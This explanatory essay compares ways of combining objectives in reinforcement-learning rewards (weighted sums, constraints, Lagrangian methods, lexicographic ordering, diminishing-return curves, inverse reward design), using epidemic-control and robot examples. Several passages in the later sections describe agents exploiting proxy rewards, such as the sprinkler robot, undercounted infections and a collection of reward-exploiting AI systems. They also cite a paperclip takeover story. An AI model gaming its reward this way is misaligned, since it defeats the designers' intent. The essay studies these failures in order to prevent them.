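Their method, EARS, has two stages. In the first, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the task and agree on a small set of measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the severity of restrictions, with a likely range for each. In the second, the program generates pairs of outcomes within those ranges. For example, one outcome might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases under looser rules. A labeller picks the better outcome in each pair, and the program fits weights consistent with those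 choices. The outcomes in a pair differ on at most two features, to keep the comparison simple, and the program selects pairs that its current candidate rewards rank differently.

The experiments covered pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two target rewards for each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated episodes matched the target's. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. In the most practical test, a language model answered the comparisons after reading a description of the objectives. The alternative was for a language model to write the whole reward from the same description. The table gives average scores for four of the six targets. The realistic description is the kind an official might write, and the detailed one also states the rates of exchange between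 objectives.

| Target reward | Realistic: written directly | Realistic: EARS | Detailed: written directly | Detailed: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, without the political penalty | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did much better on one of the insulin rewards and slightly better on most of the others. On the two targets missing from the table, which include the pandemic reward with the political penalty, both methods scored below 0.5 with either description. The surprise is how little the detailed description helped. For the pandemic reward in the table, it states outright that one percentage point of critical cases equals the maximum restrictions, but the rewards written from it scored no better than those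 written from the vaguer text. (With three runs per method, the drop from 0.68 to 0.58 is within the noise.)

EARS scored 0.94 on this pandemic reward when the target reward guided the answers to 2,000 comparisons. That score is somewhat inflated because the simulated labeller had been fitted to the same episodes used to calculate it. No human answered comparisons in these experiments, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge invented outcomes that may be physically impossible. They also did not train agents on the learned rewards, and a reward that ranks ordinary episodes well can still misrank the unusual ones that a trained agent seeks out.

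### A compromise that no weights select

Even perfectly chosen weights have a limit. For example, suppose an agent can reach three outcomes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), where the first number is the health score and the second is the economic score. All three are on the Pareto front, since none matches or beats another on both scores.

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so let the weight on health be *w* and the weight on the economy 1 − *w*. The totals are then:

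- *w* for (1, 0)
- 1 − *w* for (0, 1)
- 0.4*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 for (0.4, 0.4)

Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so one of the extremes beats the compromise for any positive weights. Vamplew and colleagues state that, in general, weighted sums miss outcomes where the front bends inwards.

An engineer tuning *w* would see this as a sudden jump. The agent sacrifices the economy completely at 0.51 and health completely at 0.49, and finer tuning will not produce anything in between. If the compromise were (0.6, 0.6), the agent would choose it for every *w* between 0.4 and 0.6, and the engineer would find it easily.

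Defenders of weighted sums can reasonably reply that a policy that chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) by coin toss at the start of each episode averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. Someone who cares only about averages therefore has no reason to choose the compromise. But maximising the weighted sum does not single out the coin toss either. At *w* = 0.5, both extremes and every mixture of them score 0.5, so the designer has to impose the mixture separately.

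Averages are good enough when the same decision is made many times and gains in one round can make up for losses in another. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a daily commuter may be happy to balance cost and comfort over a month, whereas someone else may want a reasonable balance on every trip. A country facing one epidemic is more like the second traveller, because the coin toss would leave it with either a ruined economy or a health disaster, however good the average.

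Suppose an official judges each epidemic by the worse of its two scores. The coin toss then gives 0 every time, and the compromise gives 0.4. The official's preferences meet the first four conditions of Bowling and colleagues, because the worse score is a single number that can rank every outcome. But the worse score isn't a weighted sum of the two, and it can be split into rewards for single steps only if the agent keeps a running total of both scores. Bowling and colleagues' result, which implies that a single number can express the official's preferences, is therefore compatible with Vamplew and colleagues' argument that fixed weights on the two scores cannot.

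### Choosing after seeing the trade-offs

In the second version of this position, the designer trains a set of policies that balance the objectives differently, and the people responsible pick one after seeing what each would achieve.

Hayes and colleagues argue for this because the usual procedure can miss a much better policy. An engineer guesses some weights, trains the agent and adjusts the weights until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second explored several ways of combining the objectives and found some better policies.

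*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to Belgium's exit from its first lockdown. The simulator divides the population into ten age groups and tracks people through ten stages, from susceptible through several degrees of illness to recovery or death. Steven Abrams, a co-author, had earlier fitted this model to Belgian hospital admissions and antibody surveys with other colleagues. At each step the agent sets three numbers between 0 and 1, which scale contacts at work, at school and in leisure time. In the simulation, people adjust to new rules gradually, and chance affects how the outbreak develops.

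The agent receives two separate scores, one for the share of the population that the virus affects and one for the social burden of the restrictions. A single neural network learns the policies for the whole front. The method makes no assumption about the front's shape, so it is not limited to outcomes that a weighted sum can reach.

Reymond and colleagues report that the policies covered the full range of restrictions, and that they minimised the social burden when hospital admissions were low enough. This gives officials a real choice of policies, but nobody knows how close these are to the best possible set, because the true front for this problem is unknown. Reymond and colleagues approximated it with the best policies from all their own runs. A measure based on that approximation can show that one run missed something another run found, but it can't detect a good policy that every run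 missed.

Choosing a policy after seeing the trade-offs still implies a rate of exchange between the objectives. In the Brussels heating example, an owner who chooses the planner with comfort as a limit over the controller with the next lower energy use is valuing each kelvin-hour of discomfort avoided at 0.066 kWh/m² or more. Making that choice when the energy use and discomfort are known is much easier than setting the rate in advance.

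### Tuning the weights automatically

If people can say what counts as success, a program can search for weights that achieve it. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots with a method called MORSE. The designer supplies a test of success, such as whether the robot covers 2 metres within 10 seconds without exceeding a safe torque. They also supply several simple rewards, such as one for speed and one for smooth movement, but no weights.

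MORSE trains a policy on the current weights and then adjusts the weights in the direction that should raise the success rate. If progress stalls, it may restart the policy with weights unlike those it has tried. The lower the success rate, the more likely it is to restart.

Xie and colleagues show that these jumps make good weights harder to find. They trained separate policies for a simulated walking robot with about 100 settings of three weights. Performance had many separate peaks across these settings, so a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a low one. In a pole-balancing task with conflicting rewards, adjusting the weights gradually reached a success rate of 30%. Adding regular random restarts raised it to 50%, matching the best result from a systematic search over weights.

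They then tested MORSE on eight simulated robot tasks with two to nine objectives, using eight runs for each. It did better than gradual adjustment and about as well as weights tuned by experts. But the test of success also depended partly on the expert weights, because Xie and colleagues set its limits on torque and movement by training a policy with those weights and measuring how hard it pushed the robot. The experiments therefore show that MORSE can recover good weights from a suitable target, but not how well it would do if the designer had to guess the target.

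MORSE is also of limited use in an epidemic because its search needs a definition of success, and defining success for health and the economy is the hard part. An official who sets maximum deaths and maximum unemployment has already made the main trade-off.

Other researchers train one policy that takes the desired balance between objectives as an input, so a user can change the balance without retraining. Xie and colleagues say their own aim is different, because these methods assume that someone will supply the right weights when the policy is in use. That may be an advantage for an official who wants to compare several options.

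### Cost, authority and missing objectives

Learning many policies takes a lot of computation. With nine objectives there are eight ratios to set, and trying ten values for each would take 100 million training runs. Methods that put all the policies in one network avoid most of this computation, and MORSE avoids it by searching for one good setting. Xie and colleagues warn that very large numbers of weights remain difficult.

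The people choosing face a similar problem. With two objectives, the trade-offs form a curve that a committee can look at, as in the Belgian study. Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis of military purchasing with about seventeen objectives for a single tank, and nobody can inspect a seventeen-dimensional front. Somebody has to drop or group objectives, which brings back some of the weighting that the method was meant to postpone.

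Who should choose the trade-off is a separate question. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers who set weights are making assumptions about the preferences of the real decision makers, such as a government that runs a reservoir. Vamplew and colleagues add that engineers are rarely ethicists or lawyers and may not bear responsibility for the system. Showing officials a front gives them the final choice, but engineers have still decided which objectives to include, how to measure them and which simulator to trust. Officials who want different points on the front also need some other way to settle their disagreement.

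The most serious objection, whether people choose before or after training, is that the method ignores any objective nobody listed. Suppose that one epidemic policy scores 0.8 on health and 0.6 on the economy, while another scores 0.7 and 0.6. The first dominates the second, so the method discards the second before anyone sees it. If the first policy closes schools for a year and the second keeps them open, many parents would want to know about the second.

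Separate scores do not protect against this, although Vamplew and colleagues present them partly as a safety measure. Silver and colleagues imagine rewarding an agent for every round pebble it collects, and expect it to develop sophisticated abilities in the process. Vamplew and colleagues criticise this thought experiment and compare it to the story of a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity to make paperclips. A second score for energy use would not help the humans in that story. The designer would have to think of including their welfare and find a way to measure it.

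The language models in EARS try to list more objectives by discussing what different people might care about. They then drop every objective that the available observations cannot measure, so if a simulator has no data on schooling, the reward would omit it. Vamplew and colleagues propose regular reviews after deployment, in which an overseer who notices a missing objective can have the system rebuilt. These reviews would help with closed schools, because parents would soon complain, but less with harm that takes years to appear.

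## Second position: use limits and diminishing returns instead of a plain sum

A weighted sum trades objectives against each other at a fixed rate, however bad things get. In the pandemic reward that Pan and colleagues designed, the strictest restrictions carry the same penalty as 1,000 critically ill people in a population of 100,000, whether the hospitals are empty or full. Supporters of the second position either use curves that make each further gain count for less, so that the rate changes as things get worse, or set limits that no gain elsewhere can offset.

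### Why a fixed rate can be wrong

Hospital capacity is the clearest example of a limit. *COVID-19 Pandemic Cyclic Lockdown Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning* (Arango and Pelov, 2020) simulates a region of 20 million people with 2,000 intensive-care beds. When patients outnumber beds, the simulator multiplies the chance of dying in hospital by the ratio of patients to beds, so with 3,000 patients, each is 1.5 times as likely to die. One more patient therefore leads to much more harm when the hospital is full than when it is half empty.

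A supporter of weighted sums could reply that this curve comes from the hospitals and not from anyone's values. A reward that counted deaths would already steer the agent away from overload, because the simulator produces more deaths when hospitals are overloaded. This reply works when the simulator models the harm and the reward counts it, but not when the reward counts something that comes before the harm, such as infections or occupied beds.

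Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, argue that nobody can put an exact figure on a trade-off between things people value for their own sake. They would rather have an agent avoid a very bad result on any objective than make large gains on one. They also hope such an agent would be less prone to reward hacking because it would put less pressure on any single flawed measure. They did not test this, and it depends on the measures having different flaws.

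The most practical argument for limits is that officials can often name one, such as the number of beds available, even when they can't say how much of one objective they would trade for another.

### Maximising one score within a limit

The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. At each step the agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost. The task is then:

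maximise the expected return, subject to: expected total cost ≤ *d*

Here *d* is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, and *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with several rewards as well. Because the cost is not part of the return, no economic gain can make up for breaking the limit.

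The one-day epidemic example shows how a limit differs from a sum. Suppose that 40 people would be infected with no intervention, and that intervention at full strength prevents 80% of infections. At intensity *a*, there are 40 − 32*a* infections and the economic score is 1 − *a*. The agent maximises the economic score while keeping infections to at most 25, so *a* has to be at least 15/32, or 0.469. It chooses this minimum because a stronger intervention lowers the economic score, and the objective gives no extra reward for going below 25 infections. The result is 25 infections and an economic score of 0.53.

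In the same outbreak, the gated sum led to nearly full strength, with about 8 infections and an economic score close to 0. It gives 0.04 points for each infection avoided below the limit, while the constraint gives none. Which result is better depends on whether the official cares about infections below 25, and a designer who chooses a constraint assumes the official does not.

The constraint still implies an exchange rate between infections and the economic score. If the official allowed one more infection, the intensity could fall by 1/32, which would raise the economic score by 1/32 of a point. In an outbreak of 30 potential infections, the rate is 1/24 of a point per infection, because intervention prevents fewer infections there. In an outbreak of 20, it is zero, because infections are already under the limit. No fixed weight could match all three rates. The official can also move the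 limit if the rate it implies looks absurd.

### How the agent finds the penalty

The Lagrangian method is a common way to train an agent under a constraint. It turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. In the example, the agent maximises:

economic score − λ × (infections − 25)

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

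1. Improve the policy on this combined reward, with λ held still.
2. Measure how many infections the policy leads to.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (infections − 25), or with 0 if the result is negative. The step size η is a small number that the designer picks.

While the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and the penalty rises. Once infections are below the limit, the penalty falls. It stops at zero because a negative penalty would reward the agent for infections.

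The table follows the method from λ = 0 with η at 0.001, assuming that the agent finds the best policy each time.

| Round | λ | Best intensity | Infections | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | +0.015 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0 | 40 | +0.015 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0 | 40 | +0.015 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 1 | 8 | −0.017 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0 | 40 | +0.015 |
| 6 | 0.043 | 1 | 8 | −0.017 |

The penalty λ reaches the right region within a few rounds, but the policy never settles. The best choice is no intervention when λ is below 1/32 and full strength when it is above. In the long run, the agent spends 17 of every 32 rounds with no intervention and 15 at full strength. This gives an average intensity of 0.469 and an average of 25 infections, but the agent never follows the policy the designer wanted in any single round. Setting λ to exactly 1/32 would not single out that policy either, because every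 intensity would then give the same combined reward.

A curved economic score would fix this, but changing the policy more gradually would not, since the intensity and the penalty would keep circling the solution. If the score were 1 − *a*², each further increase in intensity would lower it by more than the one before, and the best intensity would rise smoothly with the penalty. Starting from zero, λ would rise to 0.015, 0.022 and 0.026, then settle at about 0.029, where the intensity is 0.469.

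Training a neural network is less orderly, because the policy and the penalty change simultaneously and the agent can only estimate both scores. Kim and colleagues warn that a bad update to either the policy or the penalty can make training diverge.

A limit may also be impossible to meet. With 150 potential infections, full-strength intervention still leaves 30. The gated sum gives the agent no reason to act in this case, whereas the rising penalty of the Lagrangian method soon pushes the agent to full-strength intervention. But the penalty, λ, keeps rising, to about 5 after 1,000 rounds. If the simulator then switched to the outbreak of 40, λ would take about 300 rounds to fall back to 1/32, and the agent would keep everything closed throughout. A designer can cap λ, but the cap sets a maximum rate at which violations of the limit count against economic gain, so a large enough gain could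 outweigh the penalty.

Mathematical guarantees for these methods usually assume that all the limits can be met at once. The proof by Kim and colleagues requires Slater's condition, which means that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, but in an epidemic there may be no such policy.

The Lagrangian method has also been used to train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which often mix helpfulness with safety. In Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, people judged the two separately, and one model was trained to predict each. The method then maximised helpfulness with a penalty for harm, whose multiplier rose when the predicted harm was over a limit.

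### Updating the policy without a multiplier

Kim and colleagues remove the multiplier. Their method, CoMOGA, works on the updates to the policy's parameters. Each objective's gradient is the direction of change that raises its score fastest. A gradient conflict occurs when an update meant to serve all the objectives would lower the score of one of them. A weighted sum allows such conflicts because an objective with a very steep gradient can outweigh the rest, and training can then get stuck at a poor solution.

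CoMOGA instead looks for the smallest change to the policy that raises each objective by an amount determined by the user's preferences and keeps every cost within its limit. If the policy is already over a limit, the update ignores the objectives and only brings the costs back down.

The tests included simulated robots with two and four legs. The objectives were to match a commanded speed and save energy, with limits on balance, body height and footstep timing. When Kim and colleagues put the multipliers back, the robots became unstable around the limits. When they kept the new treatment of limits but used a weighted sum of the objectives, the robots respected the limits but reached a poorer set of trade-offs. The complete method met the limits in every task.

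Because the method never lowers an objective, it has to stop at whatever point of the Pareto front it reaches. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may cover only a narrow part of the front. That is a serious drawback for an official who wants to see the whole range of epidemic policies from strict to loose.

### Agents that sit at the limit

Under a constraint, 25 infections count the same as 8 if both are within the limit, so an agent that gains anything by allowing more infections will go up to the limit and stay there. Sometimes the designer wants this. Arango and Pelov wanted as much economic activity as the hospitals could bear, so they set a threshold of 1,400 intensive-care patients, 70% of capacity, and trained an agent to stay close to it by either opening the region or locking it down each day.

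Arango and Pelov's first reward penalised the gap between the number of patients and the threshold. It gave "very unstable results", with some good policies and some very poor ones. They suspect that the agent's estimates for opening and for locking down were too similar. Delay may be part of the reason, because a lockdown in their simulator takes about 11 days to reduce the number of intensive-care patients, so today's choice hardly changes the coming week's penalties.

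The second reward had two parts. The agent lost 0.1 points for each day of lockdown, so the two actions immediately received different rewards. It also lost points in proportion to the excess over the threshold, but only when the excess was more than 5%, or 70 patients. Before Arango and Pelov applied a further weight, which they tuned by hand for each model, an excess of 70 carried the same penalty as one day of lockdown, and an excess of 140 the same as two. Their limit is therefore a weighted sum in which small excesses carry no penalty, and the hand-tuned weight has the same role as the multiplier.

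They compared the agent with a simple rule that locks the region down above 1,400 patients and opens it below that number. In the hardest case, each infected person passed the disease to 1.7 others when the region was open and 0.7 during a lockdown.

| | Trained agent | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cycle | 3 days open, 6 closed | 28 days open, 48 closed |
| Peak intensive-care patients | Close to 1,400 | 3,520 |
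| Deaths in 270 days | 12,810 | 19,553 |

The rule does badly because patients keep arriving for 11 days after it triggers a lockdown, while the agent has learned to lock down in advance. Once the cycles began, the agent also kept the region open slightly less, about 30% of the time compared with about 37% under the rule.

Staying this close to a limit is safe only with a margin for error. The threshold left 600 beds spare, and the simulator has no random variation, so the effect of each lockdown was entirely predictable. A real health authority would need to set a lower threshold, and how much lower depends on a judgement about risk that the reward does not include.

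Another weakness of the standard constrained problem is that it limits an average. A policy that allows 40 infections on 17 days out of 32 and 8 on the others averages 25 a day, and it has the same average economic score as a policy that allows a steady 25. A clinic that can treat 25 people a day would much prefer the steady policy. The designer can fix this by redefining the cost as the number of infections above 25 on each day and setting its limit to zero. The fluctuating policy then has an average cost of about 8, which exceeds the limit.

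### A catastrophe cost for full hospitals

Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, combine a limit with costs that grow over time in a single reward. Every day the agent receives:

−*P* if intensive-care patients exceed a threshold

−(intensive-care patients) − *w* × (cost of restrictions) otherwise

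*P* is a large catastrophe cost. One passage in the paper sets it at 100,000 for more than 6,000 patients, but another sets it at a million for more than 5,000. The cost of restrictions depends on how many days in a row the authority has kept them at the current level or a stricter one. The table gives the daily cost before the weight *w* is applied, using natural logarithms for the mild closures.

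| Restrictions | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild closures | 35 | 120 | 172 |
| Partial lockdown | 200 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Full lockdown | 800 | 8,000 | 24,000 |

The daily penalty for mild closures grows by less each day, as if people got used to them, while the penalty for both kinds of lockdown grows by the same amount every day. With *w* at 0.2, the first day of full lockdown counts as much as 160 intensive-care patients, and the thirtieth as much as 4,800.

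The count starts again after a spell without restrictions, so the reward favours short, repeated lockdowns, whether or not people find them easier to live with. The designers may not have intended this effect. Before weighting, the penalty for one lockdown of 20 days is 168,000, while the total for two of 10 days with a break between them is 88,000. Iannucci and colleagues say that they chose the formula to illustrate realistic trade-offs, after simulations and discussions with experts, and that other users can replace it.

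Unlike a constraint, the catastrophe cost is finite. Like the gated sum, it has a flat region. Above the threshold, the reward is the same for any number of patients and any level of restrictions. An agent slightly over the threshold has a strong reason to get back under it. But if no measure can bring it back under within its 100-day planning horizon, all its choices have the same low reward.

Iannucci and colleagues fitted their simulator to intensive-care records from England and tested two controllers over 300 days from August 2020, with a new decision every 10 days. The first tightened restrictions as patient numbers passed each of three thresholds. These thresholds are part of the policy, and a search chooses the ones that give the highest reward. The second used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, and stored the estimates in a table with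 200 ranges of patient numbers and four levels of restrictions.

With *w* at 0.2, the controllers earned nearly the same reward, and both led to far fewer intensive-care patients than England actually had. With *w* at 0.5 and 0.8, both avoided strict measures and allowed more intensive-care patients, and Q-learning earned the higher reward. Its results also varied less over ten repetitions.

This does not show that threshold rules are inherently worse, because the search examined all combinations of thresholds only once, to save time, and afterwards looked near the previous choice, so a poor start could persist. Three thresholds are also easier for an official to read and argue about than a table of 800 estimates. Iannucci and colleagues themselves urge caution about the comparison with England's record, because the controllers learned to maximise the reward used to score them and the government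 was not trying to.

### Putting the objectives in order

A designer can also rank the objectives. In 1998, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed a ranking method now usually called thresholded lexicographic ordering. Every objective except the last gets a threshold, and any score above the threshold is treated as equal to the threshold. The agent compares two actions on the most important objective first and moves to the next one only if they tie.

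In the epidemic example, infections come first, with a threshold of 25, and the economy second. With 40 potential infections, all intensities from 0.469 upwards meet the threshold and count as equal on infections, so the agent chooses 0.469, which has the best economic score among them. With 150 potential infections, no intensity meets the threshold, so the agent chooses full strength because it leads to the fewest infections. This method needs no multiplier, so it has no penalty that could oscillate or grow without end.

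The problem is that the first objective has absolute priority until it reaches its threshold. In the outbreak of 150, easing the intervention from full strength to 99% would add 1.2 infections, so the agent would refuse to ease it even if doing so saved the whole economy. Risk makes this worse. If every useful action has some chance of missing the first threshold, doing nothing may always rank highest.

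Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis and expect it to become more common as objectives are added, since with several dozen, almost any action will be bad for at least one. They suggest that the agent should ask a person for help when its cautious rule blocks an action it would choose under a plain sum and it has no other usable plan. This keeps the caution but requires someone to be available to answer.

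Yu, Wu and Ke (2026), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, use an ordering to avoid writing a reward by hand. They argue that rewards are hard to design because one formula has to both define success and guide the agent towards it. In their method, the designer writes a separate set of tests for each job. Pass-fail tests check whether a whole run meets the requirements, and indicative tests measure how well it went. For an epidemic, a pass-fail test might require that hospitals never overflow, and an indicative test might measure the peak number of patients.

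The agent's goal is to pass all the pass-fail tests, and it has no incentive to do better. Yu and colleagues took the idea from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people often look for a solution that is good enough on every count. The program compares pairs of runs. A run that passes more tests ranks higher, harder tests take precedence over easier ones, and the indicative tests settle the remaining cases. The program then learns a reward that agrees with these rankings and uses it to train the policy.

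On a standard set of simulated control tasks, the method matched or outperformed rewards written by hand. Yu and colleagues also prove that training brings the policy closer to passing every test if the learned reward is higher for runs that are closer to passing. The program can't measure that closeness directly, so it uses the rankings as a proxy, and the guarantee depends on their accuracy. An agent trained this way will also stay at the limit, because a run with one free hospital bed passes the overflow test just as a run with a thousand does.

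### Letting each gain count for less

Diminishing returns avoid a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable. Multiplying the scores is one simple way to get them. If the economic score is 1, raising the health score from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the product by half, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the product by only an eighth. The agent therefore works mostly on the objective that is doing badly.

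With 20 potential infections, the health score in the one-day example is 0.2 + 0.64*a*, so the agent maximises:

(0.2 + 0.64*a*) × (1 − *a*)

The product is largest when *a* is 0.34, which gives a health score of 0.42 and an economic score of 0.66. Under the plain sum, the best choice was no intervention, which left health at 0.2. The next table compares the rules, with the number of infections in brackets. The health score cannot fall below 0, as in the 2022 reward.

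| Potential infections | Gated sum | Limit of 25 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 (20) | 0 (20) | 0.34 (14.5) |
| 30 | About 0.21 (25) | 0.21 (25) | 0.60 (15.5) |
| 40 | Almost 1 (8) | 0.47 (25) | 0.73 (16.5) |
| 150 | All choices equal | 1 (30) | All choices equal |

Under the product, the intervention gets stronger as the outbreak grows, with no jump from weak to almost complete. Maximizing the product can also select compromises that no weighted sum would select. Of the outcomes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the compromise has the highest product, 0.16, while the other two have a product of 0. However, the product still has the flat region in a very large outbreak. In a task with many steps, the agent would also need a running total of each score, as it would under a rule that judges an epidemic by its worse score.

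When scores are multiplied together, rescaling one of them, for example by multiplying every health score by ten, does not change the best intensity. The best intensity does depend on where each score reaches zero, which the infection limit TI sets in this example. Raising TI from 25 to 50 lifts the health score for 20 infections from 0.2 to 0.6, and the best intensity drops from 0.34 to 0. The designer now has to guess a zero point instead of a weight, and that guess has just as much influence.

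### Making losses count for more than gains

Smith and colleagues pass each objective's score through a curve and then add the results. A score of zero stays at zero. Their most successful curve, SFELLA, treats gains and losses differently:

ln(1 + *x*) if the score *x* is above 0

1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise

A simpler curve, ELA, uses the second line for every score. ELA never rises above 1, so an agent that already has a good score on an objective gains almost nothing from improving it. SFELLA keeps rising slowly, which leaves the agent some reason to pursue large gains.

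| Score | ELA | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −19.1 | −19.1 |
| −1 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 4.62 |

The result depends on whether the designer applies the curve to each step or to the total. Suppose an objective scores −2 one day and 2 the next. Applying SFELLA to the total of 0 gives 0, but applying it to each day and adding the results gives about −5.3. Smith and colleagues apply their curves to the agent's estimates of long-run value, so good days can make up for bad ones on the same objective.

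They compared the curves with a thresholded ordering that Vamplew and colleagues had developed for agents that should avoid side effects. In one test, BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and has to deliver two. It can carry both at once, but then has a 10% chance of dropping one, and a dropped bottle breaks. One reward is for deliveries and another penalises bottles on the floor. A separate overall score subtracts 50 for each bottle left behind. The next table gives this score averaged over 5,000 training episodes, first with the original rewards and then with one of them rescaled.

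| Rewards | SFELLA | ELA | Thresholded ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.57 | 4.61 | 2.55 |
| Delivery reward × 100 | 5.38 | −16.27 | 2.04 |
| Bottle penalty × 100 | −4.33 | 4.00 | −0.21 |
| Bottle penalty × 0.01 | 0.03 | 6.37 | 1.67 |

With the original rewards, SFELLA did better than the thresholded ordering during training, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end. SFELLA's advantage was therefore that it made fewer mistakes while learning, which would matter for an agent that has to learn in the real world. In the three other test environments, the two methods performed similarly with the original rewards. The tests did not include a plain weighted sum, so they don't measure how much the curves improve on one.

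Rescaling changed the ranking. Multiplying the delivery reward by 100 hardly affected SFELLA but made ELA perform very badly, probably because the delivery scores were then so high that ELA mapped them all to effectively 1. Multiplying the bottle penalty by 100 made SFELLA the worst of the three. Smith and colleagues designed the curves for scores between about −3 and 3, but scores in these environments vary much more widely. They suggest putting the objectives on a common scale first, which they had not yet tried.

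Scale matters a great deal under SFELLA. Offsetting a loss of 1 on one objective takes a gain of about 4.6 on another. Offsetting a loss of 2 takes about 594, and a loss of 3 takes about 194 million. If a programmer records both objectives in units half as large, a loss of 1 becomes a loss of 2, and the gain needed to offset it rises from about 4.6 to 297 in the old units. With a weighted sum, the required gain would stay the same in the old units, because halving both units doesn't change the rate at which one objective trades for the other.

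A designer who replaces a weight with a curve is still guessing at how people would trade one objective for another, and a small error in the curve's scale can stop the agent from ever making a reasonable trade. Limits are easier to check because they use familiar units, such as beds or infections. To check a curve, the designer would have to work out a few of the trades it implies and ask the people affected whether they would accept those trades.

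## Third position: treat the written reward as an imperfect guide

Weights, limits and curves all work on scores that somebody has written down. Supporters of the third position expect those scores to be flawed, so they restrict how far the agent may pursue them.

### Why no combination rule is enough

Suppose, in an invented example, that a health score counts confirmed infections and that testing is one of the interventions that lower the economic score. On a day with 20 infections, wide testing finds 16 and minimal testing finds 2. Cutting the tests improves the health score, because fewer infections enter the count, and it improves the economic score too. A weighted sum favours the cut whatever its weights, and so does a product of the two scores or a limit of 25 confirmed infections. Any rule that prefers higher scores has to prefer a policy that raises all of them, even though just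 as many people are ill. (The 2022 reward avoids this fault in simulation, where every infection is visible, but a real health authority would see only confirmed cases.)

A small test world used in AI safety research has the same structure. A robot should water tomatoes, but it also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it.

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, argues that adding constraints only moves the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints.

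The problem has also persisted across several generations of learning systems. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many by exploiting a reward. They argue that models trained on internet-scale data still do this and can be better at it. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection is evidence that such failures are varied and hard to foresee, but not of how common they are.

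### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour in them. The written reward is therefore much stronger evidence about the true reward in those situations than in any others.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no sensible value for it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through lava to save time.

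The method asks how likely a designer with a given true objective would be to write this particular reward:

probability of writing the reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the designer's situations)

The number β represents the designer's assumed competence. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each candidate is the true reward, given the written one. A candidate gains probability if behaviour optimised for the written reward would have scored well under that candidate in the situations the designer considered.

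We made up a simplified example to show what the agent learns. The designer's map has two routes to the target, one over 8 squares of dirt and one over 5 squares of grass. The written reward is −1 for each dirt square, −2 for each grass square and 0 for lava, so the agent takes the dirt route. We assume that four candidate true rewards are equally likely at first, that β is 1, and that the designer could have written either a reward that leads to the dirt route or one that leads to the grass route.

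| Candidate value per square (dirt, grass, lava) | Dirt route | Grass route | Probability after inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −10 | −8 | −10 | 32.7% |
| −1, −2, 0 | −8 | −10 | 32.7% |
| −1, −2, +10 | −8 | −10 | 32.7% |
| −1, −1, 0 | −8 | −5 | 1.8% |

The last candidate becomes very unlikely, because a designer who didn't mind grass would probably have written a reward that led to the shorter route. The first three remain equally likely because they differ only on lava, and the designer's map had none. The written value of 0 for lava is therefore not evidence of what the designer wanted.

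### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A robot that knows the lava value is uncertain can still choose to cross the lava. Suppose a new map offers a shortcut over 3 squares of lava and a longer route over 8 squares of dirt. The average value of lava across the candidates is 0, so the shortcut has an expected reward of 0, while the dirt route has −8. A robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward amounts to planning with the average candidate, which ignores the uncertainty.

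Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route whose lowest reward across the candidate reward functions is highest. The shortcut could be worth as little as −30 and the dirt route is worth −8, so the robot stays on the dirt. The same caution would keep it off the lava even if lava were worth +10 per square. The researchers acknowledge this drawback, saying that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

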